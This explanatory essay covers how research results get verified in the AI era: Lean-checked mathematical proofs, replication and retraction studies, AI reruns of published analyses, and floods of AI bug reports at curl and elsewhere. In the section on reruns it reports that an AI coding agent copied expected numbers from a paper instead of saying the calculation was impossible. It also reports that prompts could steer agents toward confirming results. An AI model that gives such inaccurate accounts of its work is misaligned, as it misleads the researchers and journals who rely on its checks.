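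The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but still requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and wide acceptance, as 科学网 explains. Two years gives experts time to find a subtle gap in a written proof. With this proof, the wait delays the prize and gives people time to understand the argument, but it can hardly add to the evidence that the theorem is true.

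A more traditional attempt appeared on the same day. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, which another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading for months. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that about eight hours later Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft and had reported them. Conrad may have known of some of these problems, and authors can sometimes repair them. Even so, public readers raised objections within about eight hours that a private reading might have taken much longer to find.

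### Whether Lean proved the right statement

Even specialists often make mistakes when they translate a theorem into Lean. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 theorems from one of the most prestigious mathematics journals. People wrote and reviewed the Lean statements, but an AI audit then found mistakes in 11 of them. FormalConjectures, a public collection of open problems written in Lean, has needed 511 such corrections across 3,604 statements.

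*Paper2Lean* (2026) found a lower error rate per statement when AI translated whole papers. Four experts compared 494 machine-translated items with the 20 source papers and judged 21 unfaithful, although Lean had accepted the proofs of all 21. Seven of the 20 papers had at least one unfaithful item. The two studies counted different things, so the lower rate does not prove that AI translates better than people.

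The October release has some gaps between manuscripts and their Lean versions. One manuscript's theorem concerns a two-dimensional simplicial complex, a shape made by joining triangles, but the Lean version leaves out the two-dimensional requirement. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) notes that OpenAI admits this in its documentation. Dropping a condition can make a theorem stronger or weaker, and a person has to understand the paper to know which.

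Checking a statement is usually much less work than checking a proof. *LeanReviewBench* gives an example in which software identified 227 items that a theorem depended on and selected 14 for a person to read. But checking a statement can still take a lot of work. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite symmetry groups. The definitions a reader would have to trust took up about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

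A different mismatch arises when Lean proves the right theorem by a different route from the paper's. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examined OpenAI's September proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down. They found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. They also proved that no general method can translate every mathematical text faithfully, and showed that this task is harder than predicting whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop.

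That theorem still allows a person to check one particular translation, and Bastounis and colleagues do not conclude that the written proof is wrong. If Lean has checked the correct statement, the fluid equations behave as OpenAI said, regardless of what the paper contains. The risk is to mathematicians who study the paper to learn its method, because they may build on an argument that neither Lean nor a referee has checked.

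### The case for absorbing results slowly

Concern about unreadable proofs predates AI-generated mathematics. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people need more than a proof to be confident in a theorem. They gain confidence as colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it, find other ways to reach the result and use the result in their own work, which also exposes errors. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis cited an estimate that mathematicians published 200,000 theorems a year, most of which others ignored. They thought long formal proofs of a program's correctness would never go through this process because nobody would want to read them.

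De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's prediction about confidence has not held up well. Mathematicians were confident in the Riemann proof within a day, before anyone had read it, because they trusted the checkers and the definitions. But that trust came from the kind of social process the three had described. Experts had argued over Mathlib's definitions for years, and programmers had found and fixed bugs in Lean. Mathematicians now have to go through that process once for the tools instead of once for every theorem.

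Henry Cohn of MIT defends slow absorption for a different reason in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026). Technical debt is programmers' term for the work that quick, messy code leaves for later. Cohn grants that AI proofs may be correct and contain new ideas, but says they are often cryptic, poorly motivated and full of needless calculation. Human proofs often start out that way too, but their authors try to clean them up. With AI proofs, that job falls to others, who get less credit for polishing a result than for finding it.

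Cohn's example of a result that was never absorbed is Shinichi Mochizuki's work on the ABC conjecture, a statement about how the prime factors of numbers behave under addition. Even if the proof is valid, Cohn writes, it has had little impact because other mathematicians could not fully understand it. The example also shows a limit of refereeing, since the dispute over whether Mochizuki's papers were right continued after a journal published them in 2021, following years of review.

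The objection has strong support among mathematicians. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published on 11 September, contains a declaration signed by 25 Fields medallists. They argue that solving famous problems is only a way to measure progress towards understanding, and that companies which treat it as a goal leave no time to isolate new methods or credit earlier work. They add that ideas from AI need willing mathematicians to develop them. The signatories drafted the text in about a week, and Tao regrets that they had no time for the wider consultation behind the Leiden Declaration, an earlier statement on AI that mathematicians could also sign.

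Tao also supports a practical rule that authors must be able to explain any result they publish. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that readers traditionally took a paper as evidence that its author had grappled with the problem, and that AI removes this presumption even if the text is identical. The rule would restore that presumption. It would also slow output to the speed at which people can learn, much as arXiv's cap limits it by count. It would probably have held back most of the October papers, since even a large team would struggle to master hundreds of results in so many fields.

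Ignoring such concerns may harm future research. Willison (2026) quotes Tao's warning that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. Mathematicians may respond by keeping promising ideas to themselves. If so, fast results today would reduce the exchange of ideas that both AI systems and people learn from.

### A proof can be useful before anyone understands it

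A checked theorem is true and other people can use it, even if nobody can explain it. Number theorists have spent decades proving results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis holds, then …". Those results became unconditional in November 2026. A rule that made Alpöge wait until someone could explain the proof would have delayed this benefit for years without making the theorem any more certain.

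Understanding can also come after publication. According to 科学网, the Fields medallist James Maynard thinks the Riemann proof is probably right and that its ideas need time. People can study those ideas only because the code is public. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the unit distance disproof has already inspired further work. However, that proof was written for people to read. Torres reports that Tao ranks new results by how well "digested" they are, and places a proof that exists only in Lean at the least digested end. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, proposes separate credit for generating a result, verifying it and making it understandable. This would reward the work Cohn describes without withholding the theorem until someone has done it.

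Mathematicians believe most of the theorems they cite because a journal accepted them. Friedman calls believing a theorem because Lean accepted it "basically an appeal to authority," and the same is true of relying on a journal. Lean's authority is easier to test because, unlike a referee's review, its checks can be rerun. Sutherland estimates that the fastest check of the Riemann proof takes under four minutes on a 64-thread computer with about 50 gigabytes of memory.

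Human-refereed papers also contain errors. The AI audit of *Annals of Mathematics* papers found that seven of the 50 theorems were false as printed because each lacked an assumption. Most of the missing assumptions were trivial. An expert would probably have supplied them without noticing, and the referees may have done so. A formal proof must include every assumption, which makes it more tedious to write but more reliable.

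Errors are more common among new papers on arXiv, which referees have often not yet seen. Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), reports a study in which OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked out each paper's main theorems and searched for explicit counterexamples. The team then verified each counterexample and classified it by severity:

| Worst problem found | 656 papers, January 2025 – July 2026 | 137 papers, August – September 2026 |
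|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Literal gap, but the intended meaning is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

The last row represents 39 papers in the earlier group and two in the later one. If the error rate had not changed, there would be only about a 1% chance of finding two or fewer, so the rate probably did fall, though the size of the fall is uncertain. A search for counterexamples also misses true theorems with faulty proofs, like those in the eleven OpenAI preprints.

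Gehrunger thinks the likely explanation is that authors now run an AI check and correct their papers before posting them. If so, authors can remove in an afternoon errors that would otherwise have waited months for a referee or reached print. But over a quarter of the later papers acknowledged using AI, and Gehrunger notes that errors may be harder for a model to detect in an argument that AI helped to write. Formalising a random sample of those papers in Lean would help distinguish the two explanations, because Lean's kernel checks every step and does not depend on a reviewer noticing the error.

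## Replication, correction and retraction after publication

Lean can confirm a theorem within hours, but no program can tell from a manuscript whether a drug works or whether people behave as a psychologist reports. Empirical results like these usually get their first independent test after publication, if ever. If those tests came soon and journals acted on them, lenient refereeing would do little lasting harm, and slow refereeing would be harder to justify.

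### What replication projects found

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) drew wide attention to the problem. It reported replications of 100 studies that three psychology journals had published in 2008. While 97% of the original studies had reported a statistically significant result, only 36% of the replications did. The effects in the replications were, on average, about half as large as in the original studies.

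The broadest evidence so far comes from SCORE, a programme funded by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 865 researchers took part, sampling social and behavioural science papers published between 2009 and 2018. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports the programme's replications of 274 positive findings from 164 papers. Other researchers reviewed each replication plan in advance, and most replications were large enough to almost certainly detect an effect of the original size.

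Forty-nine percent of the papers replicated by the usual standard of a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. A correlation of 0.25 explains about 6% of the variation in an outcome, and a correlation of 0.10 explains about 1%.

This does not mean that half the findings were false. A study that overestimates an effect by luck is more likely to get a positive result, so the effects in a sample of positive results were likely to shrink somewhat when the studies were repeated. A real effect can also depend on its setting. For instance, a 2009 experiment that showed people a picture of President Obama has no exact equivalent today. The success rate also ranged from 29% to 75% across 13 definitions of success.

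Still, all these papers had passed review, mostly at well-known journals, and a positive finding had only about even odds of replicating. SCORE did not replicate rejected papers for comparison, so it cannot show how much worse the odds would be without referees. It does allow a rough check of whether slower review goes with more replicable results. Leading economics journals take about twice as long to accept a paper as leading psychology journals, yet replication rates were between 42.5% and 49% in all three fields with more than 20 replicated papers (business, economics and psychology). With only 24 economics papers this is a weak test, but it gives no sign that the extra year or so helped.

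Replications in laboratory biology have fared no better. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative began in 2018 and published its results as a preprint in 2025. More than 50 laboratories repeated experiments from Brazilian biomedical papers that used common methods, and obtained valid replications of 47 experiments. Between 15% and 45% succeeded, depending on the criterion, and the original effects were on average 60% larger than those in the replications.

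Researchers can also test a finding without new data. They can reproduce the original analysis, or they can analyse the same data in another reasonable way to see whether the finding is robust. SCORE did both. So did the Institute for Replication, a network that organises such checks, for 110 papers from economics and political science journals that require authors to share their data and code. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026) gives its results:

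| Test | SCORE, papers from 2009–2018 | Institute for Replication, papers from 2022–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Same data, same analysis | 74% of papers reproduced at least approximately | 85% of papers reproduced |
| Same data, different analysis | 74% of reanalyses reached the original conclusion | 72% of significant estimates stayed significant |
| New data | 49% of papers replicated | 87% of significant estimates stayed significant |

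The figures in the last row are not directly comparable. The 87% comes from reanalyses that brought in data such as later rounds of a survey, and it counts individual estimates instead of papers. The first row probably reflects the journals' sharing rules. In Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, the SCORE team obtained the authors' data for only about a quarter of 600 papers. Results reproduced at least approximately for 91% of papers when the team had both data and code, and for 38% when it had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

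SCORE published its results in April 2026, eight to 17 years after the papers it tested. In that time, other researchers could build on findings that did not replicate.

### How long errors stay in the literature

A failed replication seldom leads to a retraction, because a finding can fail to recur without anyone having made a mistake. Journals retract papers for serious error or misconduct, and they are slow to do so. Steen, Casadevall and Fang (2013), in *Why has the number of scientific retractions increased?*, examined 2,047 retracted papers in PubMed and found an average of 33 months between publication and retraction. That is about ten times the roughly 100 days a biomedical paper typically takes to go from submission to acceptance.

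The average time from publication to retraction was 50 months for papers published up to 2002 and 24 months for later ones. Part of the drop is due to the study ending in 2012, since it could include a 2010 paper only if the journal had retracted it within about two years. The averages also exclude flawed papers that no journal has retracted.

Retraction does not stop people from relying on a paper. In *Continued use of retracted papers*, Hsiao and Schneider (2021) examined 13,252 passages that cited biomedical papers after their retraction and found that only 5.4% mentioned the retraction. In *Managing Verification Debt*, Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) argue that an unchecked claim does most harm once later work depends on it, because each further step makes the error more damaging and harder to trace. Citations of retracted papers are easy to catch before submission, since software can compare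 a reference list with Retraction Watch's public database.

Fraud is growing faster than retractions. In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing rapidly* (*PNAS*, 2025), Reese Richardson and colleagues found that the number of suspected paper-mill articles was doubling every 1.5 years, while retractions were doubling every 3.3 years and the whole literature every 15. At those rates, suspected paper-mill articles would increase tenfold in five years, and retractions less than threefold.

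If journals retracted a fixed share of suspected paper-mill articles after a fixed delay, retractions would eventually grow as fast as the articles. Slower growth in retractions suggests that journals are retracting a smaller share, taking longer, or both. Richardson and colleagues project that only about a quarter of suspected paper-mill articles will ever be retracted. Some suspected articles may be legitimate, and part of the growth in their number may come from investigators looking harder. But the trend began well before ChatGPT, and AI is unlikely to have slowed it by making articles easier to write.

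Journals can retract papers quickly and in bulk once they accept that a whole batch is bad. They retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023, by *Nature*'s count, and over 8,000 of those came from Hindawi, a publisher owned by Wiley. In most of the literature, though, problems come to light one paper at a time.

### Volunteers who look for errors

Unpaid investigators do much of that work, and they often publish their findings on PubPeer, a website launched in 2012. Anyone can comment there on a published paper, under a real name or anonymously, and anonymity protects junior researchers who criticise powerful ones. A typical comment points to something other readers can check, such as the same photograph of cells being used to show the results of two different experiments.

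Systematic checks of published papers can find many problems. The microbiologist Elisabeth Bik, with Casadevall and Fang, inspected the images in 20,621 biomedical papers and reported in 2016 that 3.8% contained inappropriate duplications. The duplications were visible in the papers, so referees could have caught them before publication, but few referees looked for them.

A comment on PubPeer has no formal effect unless somebody brings it to the journal, which then asks the authors for an explanation and sometimes for the original data. If the journal suspects misconduct, it usually asks the authors' university to investigate, which can take years. Universities are reluctant to find their own staff guilty, and journals gain nothing from publicizing their mistakes.

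Ortega and Delgado-Quirós (2023), in *How do journals deal with problematic articles*, examined 17,244 papers with PubPeer comments. Journals had issued a correction, retraction or other notice for only 21.5% of those that deserved one. This figure doesn't show what share of corrections begin with volunteers, which is much harder to establish because retraction notices often omit who first raised the concern.

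Topaz and colleagues found fabricated references that anyone could confirm by searching for a title, yet publishers had acted on hardly any of the affected papers at the time of the audit. This suggests that detection is not the main obstacle to correction. Faster detection by AI would reveal more problems, but editors would still have to work through them.

### Rerunning published studies with AI

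People take a long time to check even a paper with good data. *PaperRepro* (2026) notes that 347 researchers checked 110 papers for the Institute for Replication, or about three per paper. Teams worked on each paper for 13 days on average, including robustness checks. If all three people worked on each of those days, a paper took about 40 person-days. At that pace, checking the 539,000 research articles that Springer Nature published in 2025 would keep about 100,000 people busy for a year.

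The first large trial of AI for this work was discouraging. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which tried to reproduce published social science results and find errors in the code. Teams without AI reproduced 94% of the results, and teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant reproduced 91%. Teams that left ChatGPT to do most of the work reproduced 37% and took longer.

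The human-only teams also found significantly more major coding errors than the AI-assisted ones. The trial can't show why, but people may have read the code less closely when they had an assistant to ask, which would be a reason for caution even with a better model. However, a working paper on the trial, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (2025), had already appeared the year before, so the 37% comes from a version of ChatGPT that is now badly out of date. Brodeur and colleagues call that figure a lower bound.

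Later systems can run code, read the error messages and try again. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, gave two of these systems the data and code from 54 papers and had them reproduce 221 results without human help. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4% right, and Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1%. Part of the difference came from obstacles such as missing software packages and file paths that existed only on the author's computer. Claude Code got past all of them, while Codex failed to produce an answer for 17.8% of the tasks. Even on the tasks it answered, Codex got only 75.5% right.

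The papers differed from those in the trial, and the researchers had excluded results they could not reproduce exactly by running the code themselves. The jump from 37% to 93% therefore overstates the progress. *Scaling Reproducibility* (Xu and Yang, 2026) reports a similar success rate on a less selected sample, which is more persuasive. Claude organised the job while fixed programs did the calculations, and the workflow was applied to 384 papers from three political science journals. It reproduced every main regression estimate in 237 of the 251 papers with accessible materials, or 94.4%. Nearly all the failures across the full sample came from missing or restricted data.

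These results weaken one part of a common argument. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, writes that AI has made papers easy to produce without making them comparably easy to check, and cites poor scores for automated checking, including in social science. That still fairly describes most checking, but it is no longer true of rerunning an analysis when the files are available.

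AI also saves time for people who stay involved. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had five evaluators try to reproduce results from 20 machine learning and social science papers, sometimes with an AI agent and sometimes without. Working alone took 2.11 times as long. The gap is probably wider, because five of the 25 solo attempts hit the three-hour limit and none of the assisted ones did. In 19 of the 25 assisted attempts, the agent did everything after the initial set-up. However, the evaluators were all authors on the study, which measured speed without confirming that the final answers were correct.

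Some reruns take far longer because the data are hard to obtain or understand. *Supporting reanalysis and reuse of clinical trial data* describes five teams that spent several hundred hours in total reproducing the results of clinical trials. An AI agent could shorten the programming, but not the wait for permission to see patients' records.

### What a successful rerun leaves open

An AI agent that can read a paper's results may copy them instead of reproducing them. Alizadeh and colleagues gave two agents, Claude Code and Codex, ten tasks that were impossible because data or code were missing. Both agents identified all ten as impossible when they had only the files. When they also had the paper, Codex's accuracy on these tasks fell from 100% to 90%. Claude Code's fell from 100% to 63.3%, because it tended to copy the expected number from the text instead of reporting that it could not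 calculate it. A journal that wants an independent check should therefore withhold the paper until the agent has finished the calculation.

Even an honest rerun tests only whether the reported results follow from the data and code. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) argues that irreproducible calculations are more common and easier to deal with than fabricated data, which makes them a sensible place to start. But results from an invented dataset reproduce perfectly if its inventor also supplies the code. Most of the formulaic NHANES papers would also pass a rerun, because it does not reveal which analyses their authors left out.

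Robustness checks go a little further, and AI could greatly reduce the work they take. SCORE needed at least five analysts for each of 100 papers to see how much results depended on one person's choices. An AI system could try hundreds of alternative analyses overnight. Someone would still have to decide which of them were reasonable, and Brodeur and colleagues found that the AI-led teams proposed weaker checks than people did. Alizadeh and colleagues also found that subtle changes in the instructions could push an agent towards analyses that confirmed the published result. Someone who wanted to undermine the result could presumably use the same method.

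### Results that need new data

AI can help plan a replication study and write it up, but those were seldom the slowest steps. Cells grow at the same speed whether a person or an AI wrote the protocol, and a trial with a two-year follow-up lasts at least two years.

Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI eases some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

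These are scientists' own impressions. A longer list of ideas isn't bad in itself, but it harms the literature if people publish ideas with thin evidence because testing them properly would take too long. It also increases competition for laboratory time, and scientists rarely choose to replicate someone else's result over testing their own ideas.

Replication, unlike reproduction, needs data that the original study did not use, but it can still be quick if those data already exist. Of the 157 SCORE papers whose effects could be put on a common scale, 61 had replications based on existing data, such as another survey. These succeeded about as often as replications with newly collected data. An AI agent might do much of the work of a replication with existing data in days, but it is less clear how well it would do, because the work includes finding suitable data. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen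 et al., 2026) points out that most tests of such agents supply the data and code.

AI can collect some data. *Closing the Empirical Loop* describes a system that designed online experiments, ran them with human participants, analysed the results and wrote the papers. A psychologist could use a similar system to repeat a short online study within a week or two. It would not help repeat a study of how children develop or how a tumour responds to a drug.

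For everything else, someone has to choose which results are worth the months or years a replication takes. People are fairly good at spotting doubtful results. In SCORE, the best measures from two groups of human forecasters were correct 76% and 78% of the time about whether a finding would replicate, according to the Center for Open Science. None of the programme's three automated methods was consistently effective. These methods date from a project that began in 2019, so current models may do better. For now, though, an editor deciding which published claims to test first has more reason to rely on experts than on software.

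## Whether academic review copes better than other communities

Journals are slow to test and correct what they publish, but they may handle AI-generated claims better than communities that have no referees. Programmers, Wikipedia editors and forum moderators have faced a surge of AI-written contributions, and they often have to respond within hours or days.

### The argument for academia

In its strongest form, the argument makes four claims:

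1. Academia does not treat a result as established until experts accept it, so a pile of unread papers does little harm by itself.
2. Authors put their names to their work and lose standing if it is wrong.
3. When submissions surge, papers can wait in a queue until referees are free.
4. If a false result gets through, the journal can correct or retract it in public.

Richard De Millo and Richard Lipton come closest to making this argument in *The Industrialization of Noise*, their response to OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. They focus on expert acceptance and reputation, and discuss only mathematics, without comparing it to other communities.

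De Millo and Lipton propose a test based on the meetings of the American Mathematical Society, which accepts any reasonable abstract for a contributed talk. The society mainly screens out unintelligible abstracts and naive attempts at famous problems. Acceptance doesn't certify the work, but it lets a speaker try to persuade a room of mathematicians. A speaker who keeps presenting broken proofs loses their respect. De Millo and Lipton challenge AI companies to submit one theorem and send someone who can answer questions about it. In their view, OpenAI avoided that risk to its reputation by posting its manuscripts on GitHub. An audience can't check a long proof during a talk, but it can find out whether the speaker understands it.

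*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) quotes Tao, who also wants mathematicians to absorb AI results slowly, as saying "We have to slow down." By contrast, AIhub's *we risk a deluge of ai written science pushing corporate interests* (2025) argues that the present system "seems ill-equipped to cope" with the papers AI will bring. It adds that psychology journals have reformed more than economics journals, so some parts of academia may cope much better than others.

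### What happened at curl

The curl project maintains free software for transferring data over the internet, with many billions of installations. Anyone can report a vulnerability, a bug that an attacker could exploit. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), Daniel Stenberg, the project's lead developer, described a security team of seven that received three or four reports a week. On average, someone replied within an hour, and the team then took from hours to several days to decide whether a report was right.

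The project paid for genuine vulnerabilities, so people had a reason to submit AI-written reports without checking them. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes one in which neither the crash nor the function blamed for it was real. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) reports that only about 5% of submissions were valid by July 2025. The project stopped paying early in 2026.

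Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that fabricated reports have practically disappeared since spring 2026. AI played some part in all of the hundreds of reports from recent months, which are typically accurate. Ending the payments may have helped, but the models also improved. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), language models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in one academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

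Better reports did not reduce the maintainers' workload. About ten arrived per day for several days in October 2026, according to Stenberg's weekly message of 24 October. Each takes hours to days to assess, and good reports take longer than bad ones because the team cannot dismiss them quickly. If the average is half a working day, ten reports a day would keep five people busy full time.

A batch that arrived in November shows what the maintainers now have to sort through. They had joined OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that uses AI to look for vulnerabilities in open-source software, whose code anyone can read. On 5 November the service sent them 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports the verdicts that they had reached within two weeks:

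| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. The maintainers had recently raised their standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which lowered the percentage. The completely wrong report recommended replacing safe code with code that would have introduced the vulnerability the report warned about.

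In those two weeks, a fairly fast journal might have given its first response to a single paper. But a paper usually contains much more to check than a bug report, which a maintainer can often test by running code.

The curl project gets far more AI-assisted bug reports than most open-source projects. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) examines 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects and finds that the share involving AI rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. These reports tended to be more complete but not necessarily more valid. Many bug reports include a reproducer, which is code or instructions meant to trigger the bug. Maintainers rejected 23.5% of AI-generated reproducers and 5.1% of others, so reports need checking even when they include one.

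### Whether a queue absorbs a surge

A queue can absorb a surge that ends, such as the temporary rise in submissions during the pandemic. Suppose a journal can review 100 papers a month, receives 150 a month for three months, and then receives 90. It clears the backlog 15 months after the surge ends. If it instead receives 110 a month indefinitely, 120 papers are waiting after a year and 600 after five years, when a new paper waits six months for its review to start.

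AI could increase the number of papers a journal can review, but it also makes papers easier to produce, which increases the number the journal receives. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) models people as submitting a paper if they expect reaching human reviewers to be worth more than the effort of producing it. Under that assumption, AI shortens the wait only if it frees more reviewing time than the additional submissions take up. Marginal papers are the hardest to deal with because checking for errors does not remove them. The 36 ordinary bugs in the OSS Scanner batch were a similar burden, since most of the reports were accurate but not important enough to treat as vulnerabilities.

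Academic venues have coped partly by finding more reviewers. NeurIPS received 9,467 main-track submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, when it relied on more than 20,000 reviewers, according to *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026). Editors have also rejected more papers without sending them out for review. The work of these reviewers and editors, rather than the wait for review, has helped venues cope. Open-source projects have more trouble finding such people, and Stenberg says that the number of maintainers is not growing as fast as the number of reports.

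Waiting is also more dangerous in software, because users remain exposed while a report sits unread. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), Stenberg explains that the project moved a release up by a few weeks to fix one serious flaw. The release also fixed 21 lesser ones.

### Thousands of flaws waiting for a fix

Anthropic's search for vulnerabilities has produced a much larger backlog. In April 2026 the company started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects itself and records them in a public ledger. By early October it had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. It calls this manual review the bottleneck.

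The security firm VulnCheck counted the entries on two occasions. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives the September figures, and *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) updates them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives the November count of flaws awaiting a fix.

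| | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |

The number of reported flaws still awaiting a fix more than doubled, while the number of fixes rose by 15. Some of the apparent growth may come from late bookkeeping, because Anthropic had not updated the ledger for months before September. Maintainers may also have fixed flaws that the ledger does not yet mark as fixed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, argues that part of VulnCheck's criticism misreads Anthropic's figures and notes that outsiders cannot see what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products.

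Even so, finding possible flaws has become far cheaper than checking them. Stenberg quotes an example from the company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Having an engineer spend half an hour on a first look at each one would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, not including the cost of any fixes.

Anthropic checks candidate flaws before sending them to maintainers, much as careful authors check a paper before submitting it. Sending every finding immediately would move that work to people who are already overloaded. However, nobody fixes a real flaw while it waits in Anthropic's queue. Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, which suggests that most of these flaws are not urgent, but someone has to examine a flaw to learn whether it is dangerous.

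The curl project responded to its backlog by making more of its work public. Since 26 October 2026 it has asked people to report vulnerabilities of low or medium severity in the open, where volunteers can help assess and fix them, while serious ones stay private. Stenberg (2026) admits in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that public reporting gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the minor ones. The maintainers considered dismissing minor vulnerabilities, but outsiders could still have had genuine ones added to the public catalogue.

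### Communities that publish first and delete later

Wikipedia seems far more vulnerable than a journal because almost anyone can publish an article without prior approval. Its editors have made up for this by deleting articles quickly. In August 2025 English Wikipedia began letting administrators delete unreviewed AI-generated articles without the usual week of discussion, if the text contained clear signs of AI use such as chatbot remarks or references to works that don't exist. Editors have since prohibited nearly all AI-assisted contributions, according to *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026).

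Journals have been much slower to act on similar evidence, such as the fabricated references in biomedical papers. Wikipedia can delete articles more easily because a mistaken deletion does little harm and an administrator can reverse it. A retraction can damage a career, so a journal has good reason to hear from the authors first, but that does not explain why it would leave a false reference uncorrected.

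Wikipedia editors also have an easier decision to make, because the site's rules exclude original research. They only have to check whether a reliable source supports a claim, and a peer-reviewed paper usually counts as one. Wikipedia therefore depends partly on referees. If referees miss a false result, an editor who follows the rules may add it to an article.

The programming forum Stack Overflow banned AI-generated answers in December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release, because volunteers could not keep up with answers that looked convincing but were often wrong. A programmer can often test an answer by running the code, which may reveal mistakes quickly but may not expose a security hole. The ban proved hard to enforce. In June 2023 many moderators went on strike after the company, partly out of concern that they were accusing innocent users, restricted their removal of suspected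 AI posts.

A ban on AI text is quick to impose, but it excludes answers based on where they came from, not whether they are right. That was a reasonable shortcut in 2022, but as models improve, the ban keeps out more correct answers. If the curl project had perfectly enforced a ban on AI-assisted reports in 2025, it would have avoided a great deal of nonsense that year but would have missed real vulnerabilities the following year.

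Much research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, appears on the forum LessWrong. Its moderators check new users' first posts and reject many that AI has written. Under a policy from March 2025, authors who use AI must add substantial work of their own and verify what they publish. Established users post without prior approval, and readers vote and comment, often within hours. For research on current models, this avoids most of the delay that makes journal papers out of date. But a high score mainly shows that readers liked a post, so it is a poor substitute for certification unless somebody has also checked the experiments.

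### Whether a name makes authors careful

The curl project's experience supports the claim that accountable authors behave better. The Linux news site LWN reports that Stenberg asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banning offenders failed because they could open a new account the next day. Shaming them publicly worked better, but not well enough. A researcher who depends on a professional reputation cannot replace it as easily as an account.

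A name still does not guarantee honesty or care. Few researchers who used AI for astronomy papers disclosed it, and paper mills' customers sign work that others produced. Even honest authors may not check everything they submit. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that publication assumes the author has already reviewed the work, an assumption that fails when one person can produce more results than they can read. Referees then become the first people to examine the work closely. The paper argues against holding sound results back for that reason, because they are still useful.

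Communities that rely on reputation also tend to be harder for strangers to enter. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, based partly on interviews with 11 maintainers, warns that projects that close themselves off lose the newcomers who would eventually share the work. Academia runs a similar risk when editors rely more on famous universities or when arXiv requires endorsements. A limit that applies to everyone is fairer. The curl project now allows each contributor two open proposed code changes at a time, and Boboris announced a similar monthly cap for arXiv.

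### How quickly mistakes get corrected

Journals correct errors poorly, even though their published record is easy to consult. Retractions are slow, and later authors often overlook them. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* describes how readers' findings also get scattered. One reader may check a paper's main lemma, another may run its code and a third may find an unfair comparison, but they leave their findings in private notes, in code repositories and on social media, so the next reader has to repeat the work or trust the journal's name.

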